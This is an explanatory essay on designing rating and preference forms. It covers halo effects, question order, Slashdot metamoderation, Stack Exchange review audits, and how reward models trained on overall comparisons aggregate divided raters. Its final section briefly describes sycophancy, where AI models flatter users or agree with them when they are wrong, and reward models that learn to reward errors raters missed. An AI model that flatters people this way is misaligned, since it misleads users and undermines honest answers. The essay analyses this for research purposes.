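People can rate the qualities of one item very differently when the differences are obvious. In one experiment, readers gave an imaginary restaurant almost nine stars out of nine for its food and fewer than four for its atmosphere. But a rating on one dimension can influence the ratings on others, and all of them can influence an overall rating collected on the same form. The amount of separate information a developer gets therefore depends on which questions the form asks and in what order.

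### Detecting a halo effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. He had noticed that army officers' ratings of their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more closely than seemed plausible.

As with karma and agreement votes, a high correlation between ratings doesn't prove a halo effect. In the early 2010s, Wikipedia's Article Feedback Tool asked readers to rate how trustworthy, objective, complete and well written an article was. A carefully edited article may deserve high ratings on all four.

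An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations by changing one quality and keeping the others constant. Nisbett and Wilson did this in 1977 with two filmed interviews of the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version rated his appearance and accent more favourably, although these were the same in both. An AI developer could insert a factual error into a response without changing its style, then check whether ratings of its tone fall.

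An easier method is to compare ratings from the same person with ratings from different people. If a rater's accuracy scores predict their own tone scores much better than other raters' tone scores, part of the correlation probably comes from the rater's general impression. This method needs individual ratings, so it wouldn't work with the public totals of Yelp's "useful", "funny" and "cool" votes. Like forum totals, those also depend on how many people read each review.

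### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random inconsistency has the opposite effect to a halo, since it makes two dimensions look more separate than they are. A rating's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects something stable about the item, and not chance. Researchers often estimate it from the correlation between two raters' scores for the same quality. They can then correct the correlation between two dimensions:

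r_true = r_observed/√(rel₁ × rel₂)

Here rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the two ratings. The formula treats each rating as a stable part plus random error. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, they increase the spread of each set of ratings but not their shared variation. A correlation divides shared variation by total spread, so the errors lower it.

If ratings for accuracy and completeness correlate at 0.63 and each has a reliability of 0.7, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.63/√(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.90. The correction raises the estimated share of variation that the two ratings have in common from about 40% (0.63²) to 81% (0.90²), so the two questions measure nearly the same thing.

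The estimated true correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities. If both were 0.9, the same observed correlation would give an estimate of only 0.70. If both were 0.5, the formula would give 1.26, which is impossible for a correlation and would mean that the reliability estimates are too low or that the errors are related after all.

A halo effect makes the errors related. Someone who likes a response may rate both its accuracy and its completeness too highly, and the correction would then exaggerate how similar the two qualities are. It is safer, including in preference datasets, to pair one rater's accuracy scores with another rater's completeness scores. If that lowered the observed correlation from 0.63 to 0.42, the corrected figure would be 0.60 instead of 0.90, and the two questions would have much more separate content.

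The second question could still be useful even if the true correlation were 0.90. A correlation describes the whole dataset, most of which may be responses that are good or bad in every way. A developer may care most about the exceptions, such as a fluent, friendly response that cites an invented source.

### Repeated ratings

Ratings can also match because the rater never considered them separately. The Chinese hotel-booking site Qunar asks guests for an overall rating and for ratings of features such as service and location. *The value of rating diversity within multidimensional rating system* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.7 million reviews of hotels in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. In about 77% of reviews, every feature had the same rating as the hotel overall.

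Rating each feature takes extra effort, which may explain some of the repetition. But Qunar's form automatically copied each guest's overall rating to every feature, and guests had to change any they disagreed with. Liu, Li and colleagues think this default may be the main cause. The 77% is therefore weak evidence about how many people would repeat a rating on a blank form. Some guests may also have left the copied ratings unchanged because they agreed with them.

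Repetition on this scale could produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose 77% of raters give the same score on two dimensions, copying one to the other, and the other 23% give unrelated scores. If both groups have the same average and spread on each dimension, the correlation across all raters is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0 = 0.77. An analyst might conclude that the dimensions are nearly the same, even though the scores were unrelated among raters who considered each dimension separately. Correcting for unreliability would raise the figure further.

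Readers did seem to value varied ratings, since reviews that had them received more "useful" votes even after the researchers accounted for length, photos and age. In their model for Shanghai, a review with four five-star ratings and one three-star rating would get roughly 20% more votes than one with five identical ratings. The gain is small in absolute terms, because there was only about one vote for every eight reviews. It was also concentrated among negative reviews, where varied ratings could show readers what had gone wrong. Guests who changed the default may have written better reviews in other ways, so the varied ratings may not have caused all the difference.

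Extra rating questions don't always make people write less. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Mechanisms of Information Sharing* (2018), compared TripAdvisor reviews by people who sometimes rated individual dimensions and sometimes gave only an overall rating. Their reviews were about 32 words longer when they rated the dimensions, and covered slightly more aspects of the restaurant. The questions may have reminded them of things to mention, but they may also have been more willing to fill in the extra ratings when they had more to say.

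### What happened when TripAdvisor added dimensions

In January 2009, TripAdvisor began letting diners rate a restaurant's food, service, atmosphere and value as well as giving an overall rating, while Yelp continued to ask only for an overall rating. *The Value of Multidimensional Rating Systems* (Chen, Hong and Liu, 2018) used this difference to estimate the effect of the new questions. According to Liu, whose dissertation contains a version of the study, the sample was 1,207 New York restaurants that appeared on both sites.

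Comparing the same restaurants on both sites helps rule out changes in the restaurants themselves as an explanation. If a new chef improves the food, ratings should rise on both sites. The researchers therefore subtracted the change on Yelp from the change on TripAdvisor. *Online Appendices for “The Value of Multi-dimensional Rating Systems”* gives the figures for 2007–2010, adjusted for the season and the number of reviews. Yelp's ratings fell by 0.039 stars out of five after January 2009, while TripAdvisor's rose by 0.114. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.153 stars.

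With data from all years up to 2013, the estimate is 0.402 stars. The effect may have grown as diners added more dimension ratings, and the original analysis found larger increases for restaurants that had more of them. But over a longer period, ratings on the two sites are more likely to diverge for unrelated reasons, such as the sites attracting different users. The comparison assumes that without the new questions, ratings on both sites would have changed by the same amount. The sites had similar ratings before 2009, which makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it holds for later years.

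Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to better choices. A diner who cares about service can't tell from a single overall rating whether a restaurant earned its 4.5 stars for service or food. Separate ratings should help that diner pick a more suitable restaurant, enjoy the meal more and leave a higher rating.

The researchers tested this explanation with an experiment in which people read about restaurants and said whether they would go there for lunch. Two groups saw the same information, except that one also saw ratings on separate dimensions. The researchers report that these ratings helped people find restaurants that suited them and made them more confident in their choices. This supports the explanation, although participants only said what they intended to do.

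The new questions might instead have changed how diners filled in the form. Thinking about the atmosphere, for example, might raise someone's overall rating even if the meal was no better. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone read the same four short restaurant reviews. Participants then gave an overall rating in one of four ways: on its own, after a reminder to consider several qualities, before rating the dimensions, or after rating them. The four groups' average overall ratings differed by no more than 0.03 stars, which could easily be due to chance.

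### How dimension ratings can change the overall rating

Schneider and colleagues ran seven experiments and reached a different conclusion. They randomly assigned people to give only an overall rating or to rate several dimensions as well. Participants saw no previous ratings, so any difference between the groups couldn't have come from using those ratings to make better choices.

In the restaurant experiments, participants read about an imaginary visit, watched a short film as a distraction, and then rated the restaurant. Other participants rated a film they had just watched, and students rated their own university. All ratings were out of nine stars. The table shows the results from six of the experiments when participants rated the dimensions before giving an overall rating. The rows for five and ten dimensions come from the same experiment.

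| What people rated | People in experiment | Overall rating alone | Average dimension rating | Overall rating after dimensions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, four dimensions | 166 | 6.23 | 7.17 | 6.75 | +0.52 |
| Restaurant, four dimensions in random order | 826 | 6.33 | 6.85 | 6.60 | +0.27 |
| Restaurant, five dimensions | 392 | 6.44 | 7.13 | 6.84 | +0.40 |
| Restaurant, ten dimensions | 392 | 6.44 | 6.64 | 6.58 | +0.14 |
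| Stop-motion film | 192 | 5.87 | 6.68 | 6.02 | +0.15 |
| Martial arts animation | 198 | 5.72 | 5.05 | 4.69 | −1.03 |
| Own university | 142 | 6.15 | 6.65 | 6.87 | +0.72 |

The overall rating always moved toward the average dimension rating, though the changes for ten dimensions and for the stop-motion film were small enough to be chance. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people judge from whatever comes easily to mind, so someone who has just rated the food and service will rely on those more than on things the form didn't mention.

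The overall ratings for the animation and the university differed from the averages of their dimension ratings, possibly because people gave some dimensions more weight than others. For example, the animation scored only 3.18 for its story, which would lower its overall rating sharply if viewers cared most about the story.

The remaining experiment, with 847 people, varied which dimensions the form included. Everyone watched the same animation and rated three dimensions before giving an overall rating. People whose form left out the story rated the animation 5.70 stars overall. Those whose form left out the quality of the video stream, which scored well, rated it 4.95. Replacing one question therefore changed the overall rating by 0.75 stars.

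These experiments show that the questions can matter, but they show less clearly what happens in people's minds. As further evidence for their explanation, Schneider and colleagues point out that dimension averages and overall ratings correlated more strongly among people with very high or very low averages than among those in the middle (0.94 versus 0.49 for the animation). But a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation whatever people are thinking, so this difference adds little support for their explanation.

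### Asking for the overall rating first

If earlier answers influence later ones, asking for the overall rating first should keep the dimension ratings from affecting it. In the experiment with 826 people, participants who gave the overall rating before the dimensions averaged 6.52, compared with 6.33 for those who gave only an overall rating. This difference of 0.19 stars was smaller than the difference when the dimensions came first, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068).

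Schneider and colleagues had expected no difference. They suggest that some people changed their overall rating after considering the dimensions. In the same experiment, reminding people to think about food, service, value and atmosphere without asking them to rate these produced a similar difference of 0.18 stars, which was also not significant.

Asking for the overall rating first may have distorted the dimension ratings instead. People gave the restaurant's atmosphere, its weak point, 2.98 stars when they rated the dimensions first and 3.61 when they had already given a fairly good overall rating. Judging by the spread of the ratings, this gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. It looks like a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the rating of a poor feature. The ratings for food and service, already near the maximum, barely changed.

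Question order can also change how closely two answers correlate, so a correlation between dimensions partly reflects the form used to collect the ratings. Schneider and colleagues describe a survey by Schwarz and Strack that asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life overall. The two answers correlated at 0.18 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question came first. An analyst who saw only the marriage-first results might have concluded that life satisfaction depends mostly on marriage.

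Asking for the overall rating on a separate page may reduce the influence of the dimension ratings on it. In a further check with 454 people, rating the dimensions on one page raised the overall rating on the next page by 0.20 stars, compared with 0.52 stars when all the questions shared a page. The 0.20-star increase was not quite statistically significant.

### The dispute over the cause

Schneider and colleagues argue that better choices can explain only part of TripAdvisor's increase. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults consulted reviews, and note that TripAdvisor showed dimension ratings only on each restaurant's own page. Many diners therefore wouldn't have seen those ratings before choosing.

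They also criticise the experiment in which Chen and colleagues found no effect from the form. Its participants rated a restaurant from four reviews of two or three sentences each, which gave them little basis for judging separate dimensions. The participants were also summarising other people's opinions, and such a summary may be harder to shift than a judgement of one's own experience. Schneider and colleagues' restaurant experiments partly share this weakness because their participants only read about a visit, but the film and university experiments don't.

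The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Liu describes an experiment with the same four groups, in which participants also divided 100 points among the dimensions to show how much each had counted. The table gives the approximate averages for people who spent long enough on the task.

| Dimension | Weight when giving only an overall rating | Weight after rating the dimensions |
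|---|---|---|
| Food | 40% | 18% |
| Service | 25% | 20% |
| Atmosphere | 18% | 25% |
| Value | 16% | 37% |

Rating the dimensions seems to have changed what people said they cared about. Such a change needn't affect the average overall rating. If a restaurant is about equally good in every respect, any set of weights will give it about the same score. An experiment that compares only average scores could therefore miss a change in how people judge.

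The weights are uncertain, because people may not know how they reached a rating. Liu estimated diners' opinions from the text of their reviews and found that the overall rating depended less on value after TripAdvisor added dimensions, but in the experiment it depended more on value. In both analyses, it depended less on food.

Evidence from TripAdvisor is also mixed. Liu found no difference between the overall ratings that the same reviewers gave with and without dimension ratings (−0.008 stars, with a margin of error of about 0.08). This makes it unlikely that filling in the dimensions caused the whole increase of 0.15 stars. But reviewers who left the dimension questions blank could still see them, which might have affected their overall ratings. By contrast, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used hotel reviews and a randomised experiment in *How does the number of attribute ratings affect a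 product’s overall rating?* and found that people who rated more attributes of a hotel tended to give higher and less extreme overall ratings.

Diners may have used the new ratings to choose better restaurants, and the rating form may also have affected how they scored those restaurants. Only the form's effect matters much for paid raters of AI responses, because they don't use other people's ratings to choose what to judge.

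### Choices for a preference form

The restaurant and film studies asked people to score one item at a time, while preference data usually come from comparisons. Some of the effects would cancel out in a comparison. If a question about tone raises the overall score of both responses by half a star, the rater still prefers the same one.

A change in weights is more serious because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose restaurant A scores 5 for food and 3 for value, restaurant B scores 3 for food and 5 for value, and they are equal on everything else. With the weights in the left-hand column above, A wins by 0.40 × 2 − 0.16 × 2 = 0.48 stars. With the right-hand weights, B wins by 0.37 × 2 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.38 stars. A similar change could reverse a preference between an accurate response and a friendly one.

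A form that asks about tone, politeness and formatting before the overall preference might lead raters to give accuracy too little weight. Developers could reduce this risk by asking about every quality they expect to matter, then checking whether removing one changes the overall preference. Schneider and colleagues recommend testing the mix of questions on a large scale. They also suggest using the effect deliberately, such as by adding a question about environmental impact so that greener products get better overall ratings. An AI developer could similarly add a question about honesty, but the overall preference would then partly reflect the developer's priorities.

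The restaurant experiment gives only limited support for the idea that longer lists of dimensions might distort the overall rating less because they leave out fewer of the things that matter. Its ten dimensions included less important ones, such as opening hours and years in business, which brought the average dimension rating close to the original overall rating. The smaller effect could therefore come from the choice of questions rather than their number. The overall ratings after five and ten dimensions also differed by only 0.26 stars, less than two standard errors. Since each question takes time, a developer has little reason to ask ten when a few cover the qualities that matter. Two questions that correlate at 0.90 after a proper correction are good candidates for merging, unless the rare cases where they differ are important.

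When a form asks for both an overall preference and judgements on separate dimensions, asking for the overall preference first seems better. Schneider and colleagues cite survey research in which general questions affected answers to specific ones less than the reverse. The form should save the first answer before showing the dimensions, so that raters can't change it, and show the dimensions in random order to spread any advantage from coming first or last. Qunar's experience is a reason to leave every answer blank at the start and let raters say that two responses are equal on a dimension.

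A site can keep overall and dimension ratings from influencing each other by asking for only one kind, as Schneider and colleagues suggest. If it collects only dimension ratings, it can calculate a summary from them and let readers choose the weights. A developer who collected only dimension ratings would also have to choose weights, and would lose any consideration that the form didn't cover. Giving the two forms to different, randomly chosen raters also keeps the dimensions from influencing overall preferences, but it requires more raters and doesn't show how any one person weighed accuracy against tone.

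None of these designs shows which overall judgement is correct. A rater who has just considered accuracy may now give it too much weight, or may have given it too little before. Schneider and colleagues propose checking which kind of rating changes less when people repeat it, and which better predicts what they later buy. For AI responses, a developer could ask raters to judge the same pairs again some weeks later, or compare their preferences with the choices they make after checking the facts.

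## Does rating the raters find bad judgements?

A second layer of votes can identify people who repeatedly judge against their community's standards. It is much less useful for checking whether those standards are right, and it doesn't correct the bad votes. The most detailed evidence comes from Slashdot, where users moderated comments and other users marked those decisions as fair or unfair, a step Slashdot called metamoderation.

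### How Slashdot checked its moderators

At first, Slashdot's staff deleted annoying comments. As the site grew, its founder, Rob Malda, picked about 25 people to raise or lower comments' scores, and later 400 more who had written good comments. According to Slashdot's older FAQ, several dozen of the 400 abused their powers and lost them immediately. Malda could monitor 25 moderators but not 400, so when he opened moderation to most regular readers, he limited how much any one of them could do.

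By 2003, every comment on Slashdot had a score between −1 and +5. Comments from logged-in users normally started at 1 and anonymous ones at 0, but a user's karma could raise the starting score to 2 or lower it to −1. The software regularly chose moderators from users with good karma and gave each five points to use within three days. Lampe and Johnston report in *Follow the (Slash) dot* that in one week of September 2004, 67,000 users were eligible and the site selected about 5,000 a day.

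Moderators used each point by picking a label, such as "Insightful" (+1) or "Troll" (−1), from a menu. Moderators could not post in a discussion they were moderating.

Metamoderators then saw some of these decisions, each with the original comment and the chosen label, and marked each one fair or unfair. The marks affected the moderator's karma and so their chance of moderating again. Slashdot started metamoderation to find out whether moderation was working, and only later used it to remove bad moderators, according to an FAQ quoted in Masters of Media's *Blog analysis* (2007).

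### Direction without dimension

Slashdot's labels cover several dimensions. An "Insightful" comment offers a new way to see the story, while an "Informative" one adds facts. But the score shows only the total, so a comment that starts at 1 reaches 4 with either three "Informative" labels or two "Funny" and one "Insightful".

One user asked Malda to separate the point from the label, because a comment can be flamebait and still be excellent. Malda refused, saying such cases were too rare to justify a more complicated menu and that the change would invite abuse.

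The site did use the labels in some ways. "Funny" raised a comment's score but stopped earning karma for the comment's writer. Readers could also set their display to favour comments with a particular label, as Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc* explains.

Metamoderation mostly ignored bad judgements. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* advises someone who would have chosen "Informative" instead of "Insightful" to mark the decision fair and move on, because both labels add one point. A moderator who called every good comment "Insightful" could therefore have a perfect record. The fairness marks are evidence about whether moderators pushed comments in the right direction, but they provide very little evidence about whether people can tell one dimension from another.

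### Two months of fairness marks

Lampe and Resnick's logs from the summer of 2003 contain 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 metamoderations, or about 5.4 metamoderations per moderation. The logs cover 24,069 people who moderated, with a median of seven decisions, and 18,799 who metamoderated, with a median of 25 marks.

Metamoderators agreed with 92% of moderations overall, but with only 77% of negative ones, compared with 94% of positive ones. The logs don't show why. Some moderators may have marked comments down because they disagreed with them, which was against the guidelines, or more of the negative decisions may have been borderline.

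Slashdot's own figures from April 2003 are similar, and also compare ordinary users with the site's paid editors:

| Decisions marked fair | Ordinary users | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Negative | 79.1% | 83.6% |

The editors' better record on negative decisions doesn't necessarily mean they had better judgement, because a fairness rate depends partly on which comments someone chooses to moderate. The editors often dealt with users who had flooded a discussion with junk, and few metamoderators would object to negative decisions on those comments.

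The moderations themselves suggest more disagreement. Of the comments that anyone moderated, 15% received both positive and negative votes. But 48% received only one vote, so moderators could not disagree about them. Among the rest, about 29% (15/52) had votes in both directions. Some of these mixed votes may not reflect a real dispute, since Slashdot offered the label "Overrated" for decent comments whose scores had risen too high.

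Very few moderators had consistently poor records. Only 453, about 2%, had more than half of their marks go against the direction of their decisions, while 72% had more than five-sixths of their marks in their favour. Only 14% had no unfair marks, so a single unfair mark was almost no evidence of bad judgement.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose good moderators receive fair marks 92% of the time, bad moderators receive them 50% of the time, and 2% of moderators are bad. How likely is a moderator with six fair marks out of ten to be bad?

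A bad moderator would receive a given sequence of six fair and four unfair marks with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. For a good moderator, the probability is 0.92⁶ × 0.08⁴, or about 0.000025, so this record is about 39 times as likely to come from a bad moderator. But good moderators outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so the odds that this one is bad are 39/49, or about 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 45%.

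More checks make the answer clearer, even if the share of fair marks stays at 60%:

| Fair marks | Probability that the moderator is bad |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 5 | 11% |
| 6 out of 10 | 45% |
| 12 out of 20 | 97% |
| 18 out of 30 | 99.9% |

Each unfair mark multiplies the odds by 6.25 (0.5/0.08) and each fair mark multiplies them by 0.54 (0.5/0.92), so about three fair marks cancel one unfair mark.

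The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If 5% of moderators were bad instead of 2%, the same six marks out of ten would give a probability of 67%. Lampe and Resnick's 2% is only a rough estimate, because some of the 453 may have made just one or two decisions and been unlucky. Also, a moderator who was really fair half the time would often have received slightly more fair marks than unfair ones.

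The meaning of a moderator's marks also depends on whether the decisions were positive or negative. If good moderators match the site's averages, they receive fair marks for 94% of positive decisions and 77% of negative ones. Six fair marks out of ten would then imply a 69% chance of a bad moderator if all ten decisions were positive, but only a 3% chance if all ten were negative. A rule that removed everyone with six or fewer fair marks out of ten would remove about 18% of the good moderators who only marked comments down, and their work is needed to deal with spam. A fair system would compare them with others making the same kind of decision.

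The calculation also treats every mark as independent, although ten marks on ten different decisions are better evidence than ten marks on two. The average moderation has more than five marks, so ten marks could come from only two decisions, and one controversial decision could account for half of a moderator's record.

### Agreement and accuracy

Lampe and Resnick used the marks to measure consensus about Slashdot's norms, and they work well for that purpose. They are a riskier measure of accuracy, because moderators and metamoderators belonged to the same community. If most members share a false belief, metamoderators will tend to mark moderators as fair for promoting comments that repeat it and as unfair for marking those comments down. The calculation above will then identify the more accurate moderators as the bad ones.

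Slashdot's users had noticed related problems. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, a user who tried to game the system reported that posts did better when their politics matched popular opinion on the site. This was one person's informal observation, but shared taste would produce that pattern. Another user complained to Malda that early comments often gained points because the writer sounded confident, and that really informative comments arrived too late. Malda replied that moderators should check links and skip comments whose facts they couldn't judge. A metamoderator who was just as impressed by confidence and as unlikely to check would have marked the original decision fair.

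Lampe and Resnick suggested asking randomly chosen users what scores a sample of comments deserved. This would show how often moderation produced the score the community wanted, without the effects of self-selection. It would still measure the community's opinion, so testing accuracy would require comparing the scores with facts established in another way.

The technology site OSNews tried to limit what users had to agree on by separating popularity from rule-breaking. Its up votes had been based on agreement, while its down votes were supposed to follow specific rules. In *some changes to moderation*, the site announced that both buttons would measure only popularity and that a separate "Report" link would handle comments that broke its terms of service. It also planned to let users vote on whether reports were fair. Reports seem a sensible place to apply this check, because a report either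 fits a written rule or doesn't, whereas a vote about personal taste can't be unfair.

### The bad vote remains

An unfair mark could cost a moderator karma, but the comment's score recovered only if another moderator happened to vote the other way. Lampe and Resnick looked at decisions that at least two-thirds of metamoderators had called unfair. Other moderators reversed 34% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones. (The paper's abstract puts the figure at about half, which its detailed results don't support.)

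Unfair negative votes were most likely to survive on comments that already had low scores:

| Score of the comment | Unfair negative votes later reversed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 25% |
| 0 | 32% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 57% |

The likely reason is that a bad vote could hide a good comment from moderators who might have corrected its score. By default, Slashdot hid top-level comments that scored below 1 and replies that scored below 4, and moderators could use the same filters as everyone else. Moderators also reversed fewer unfair negative votes on replies (35%) than on top-level comments (44%). The paper reports that the reversal rate fell from 33% to 12% for comments posted later in a discussion, but both figures are below the overall rate of 40%, so they must have a different basis and show only the direction of the trend.

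Many comments never received a vote that anyone could check. Moderators voted on 30% of comments that started at 2 but only 9% of those that started at −1, and on 48% of top-level comments but only 22% of replies. Late comments were neglected most, as described earlier. Neglected comments might have been less interesting, so Lampe and Resnick adjusted for the writer's karma, the comment's length and whether the writer was anonymous. The differences remained, although the adjusted model explained only about half of the variation in final scores.

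As a further test, they measured how long moderators took to reach the comments they did vote on. The median wait was 46 minutes for top-level comments and 120 for replies. It was 22 minutes for comments in the earliest fifth of a discussion and rose to 288 for those in the latest fifth. These delays suggest that moderators paid less attention to replies and late comments. The paper says the same of comments with low starting scores, but its figures show the opposite, with a median wait of 37 minutes for comments starting at −1 and 108 for those starting at 2.

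Delay mattered because discussions were short. Half of a typical discussion's comments appeared within 174 minutes, and more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of 4 took longer than that. Even when a correction came, many readers could already have left.

Lampe and Resnick proposed a special view for moderators that would flag new or recently moderated comments until enough people had seen them. This would address both neglected comments and uncorrected errors, which better metamoderation could not. Developers who dismiss a bad paid rater also have to deal with that rater's earlier labels, which stay in the training data unless the developers delete them or ask someone else to judge the same items.

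### Finding enough checkers

Metamoderation also needs volunteers, and a smaller site may not have them. Navarro and Simon (2008), in *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot*, studied Slashdot's Spanish sister site, which had about 34,000 users. Roughly the same share of users moderated on both sites, but only 8% of Barrapunto's comment writers metamoderated, compared with 31% on Slashdot.

A site with few checkers might concentrate its checks on people with poor reputations. *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content* (Chen, Xu and Whinston, 2009) models the same choice for checks on commenters. Some commenters care only about being read, and they try hard when the extra readers they gain now and the future value of a good reputation are worth the effort. If the site checks people with low reputations more often, these commenters may work hard until their reputations improve and then stop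 trying. Comments from people with high reputations can then be worse on average than comments from people with low reputations, although targeting low reputations may still be the best use of limited checks. The model doesn't cover raters, but if a site stopped checking its most trusted raters, they would have a similar opportunity to stop trying.

### Checks with known answers

A site can also test raters by giving them some items whose correct answers are already known. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, does this with users who review other people's posts. Some reviewers had been approving everything without reading it, so the network began mixing tests, called review audits, into their work.

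According to Meta Stack Exchange, the software tests reviewers with known bad posts, which the site has already deleted as spam or very low quality, and known good posts, which have many upvotes and no downvotes. It tests people who review edits by inserting random words into a post, which creates an edit that looks plausible but makes no sense. It also hides the real vote count and the writer's identity. A reviewer who fails sees an explanation, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension of several days or longer.

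A clear audit can be much more informative than a fairness mark. Suppose that 2% of reviewers are careless, and that careful reviewers pass 98% of audits while careless ones pass half. A reviewer who fails two of four audits then has a 77% chance of being careless. With the earlier figures for Slashdot, two unfair marks out of four would give only 19%.

This advantage depends on the audits' answers being right. If one audit in ten has the wrong answer, careful reviewers will pass only about 88% of audits, and the 77% falls to 11%.

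Some audits have wrong answers, partly because Stack Exchange takes many of the answers from ordinary votes. According to Meta Stack Exchange, visitors sometimes upvote posts that break the rules, and some downvotes express disagreement rather than poor quality. An audit based on such votes has the same problem as the single-axis votes themselves. Chris S, a moderator on Server Fault, a Stack Exchange site, wrote that reviewers passed most audits easily but failed more than half in some areas, where many of the posts could have gone either way. In some queues, the "correct" answer was whatever a moderator had done. An earlier version of the post said that when Chris S graded the failed reviews by hand, the pass rate was above 90%. The revised version omits this figure, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the answers may have been wrong more often than the reviewers.

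Some audits also penalised careful behaviour. Several users reported failing as soon as they opened the menu for closing a question, even though they only wanted to see why others had voted to close it. One said they had given up reviewing because the audits felt insulting.

There is little public evidence on whether audits improve reviews overall, because only moderators and staff can see the full results. In moderators' anecdotes, some reviewers who had approved everything did good work after a suspension, but at least one kept failing through five short bans. A proper test would randomly vary how many audits reviewers receive and have experts grade their ordinary reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in.

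Even accurate audits mainly catch inattention. A reviewer can judge every obvious case correctly and still favour their own side on difficult ones. Meta Stack Exchange asks users to report people who review badly but pass every audit. Harder test items might expose such reviewers, but the site is also most likely to have the wrong answer for those items. Companies that pay people to review content have the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) notes that many audit procedures themselves contain human error and subjective judgements.

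## What does a reward model learn from one overall comparison?

A reward model trained on overall preferences learns which responses tend to win. It doesn't learn how much each win mattered to the rater, and it can learn to reward errors that raters missed. These problems do little harm if raters share the same priorities and can see the faults in each response. The best-studied failure is sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong. Human preferences probably contribute to it, but not in every dataset or on every prompt.

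### When raters use different criteria

Suppose response A is accurate but curt, while response B is charming but contains an error. Of the raters, 60% choose by tone and pick B, and 40% choose by accuracy and pick A. The data record only the winner of each comparison.

Let d be B's score minus A's. The Bradley–Terry model gives B a probability of winning of p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and the best-fitting d maximises the average log-probability of the recorded choices:

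0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

This expression changes at the rate 0.6 − p as d increases, so it peaks at p = 0.6, where d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in B's favour.

This calculation leaves out how serious B's error is. Whether B misspells a name or recommends a lethal dose, the accuracy raters pick A every time and the gap is 0.41. To show what this misses, the table assumes we can measure how much each rater gains from getting the response they prefer.

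| B's error | Gain from B for each tone rater | Gain from A for each accuracy rater | Better response on average | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | B, by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.41 for B |
| Serious | 1 | 10 | A, by 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 | 0.41 for B |

The gap would also be 0.41 if all the raters used the same criteria, found the responses almost equally good, and each had a 60% chance of picking B. More labels would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the raters were sharply divided or found the responses almost equally good.

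Comparisons of other responses help only partly. If two responses are equally warm but only one is accurate, the 40% of raters who judge by accuracy pick the accurate one and the 60% who judge by tone split evenly, so the accurate response wins 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the reward model can learn that accuracy is good. But the size of the gap depends on how many raters care about accuracy, not on how much they care.

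### The link to voting

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they used and random lapses of judgement. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count.

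The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates it with five people ranking three colours:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, even though three of the five voters prefer blue to both alternatives.

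The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order because its best fit predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so the option with more wins must have the higher score. Fitting the model to these votes puts red about 0.31 above blue, so it predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% would.

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so the ranking of two responses can depend on what else raters compared them with. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters put red last, blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have a similar incentive to misreport when their labels train a model.

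The theorem assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that it also requires a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models must generalise from limited data, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a language model has a vast range of possible outputs, while an election has a fixed list of candidates. The Borda count therefore indicates what training favours but doesn't exactly describe a trained reward model.

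RLHF may also respect majorities more often than the colour example suggests. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating standard voting principles. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), it found that if a single rater labels each comparison, RLHF picks the option that beats every other head to head, when there is one. But this wouldn't help the accuracy raters, because B beats A by 60 to 40. Majority rule also ignores how much each person has at stake.

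Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a small inconvenience but deprives a few of information they badly need. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no fixed procedure can always work out which response has the higher average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

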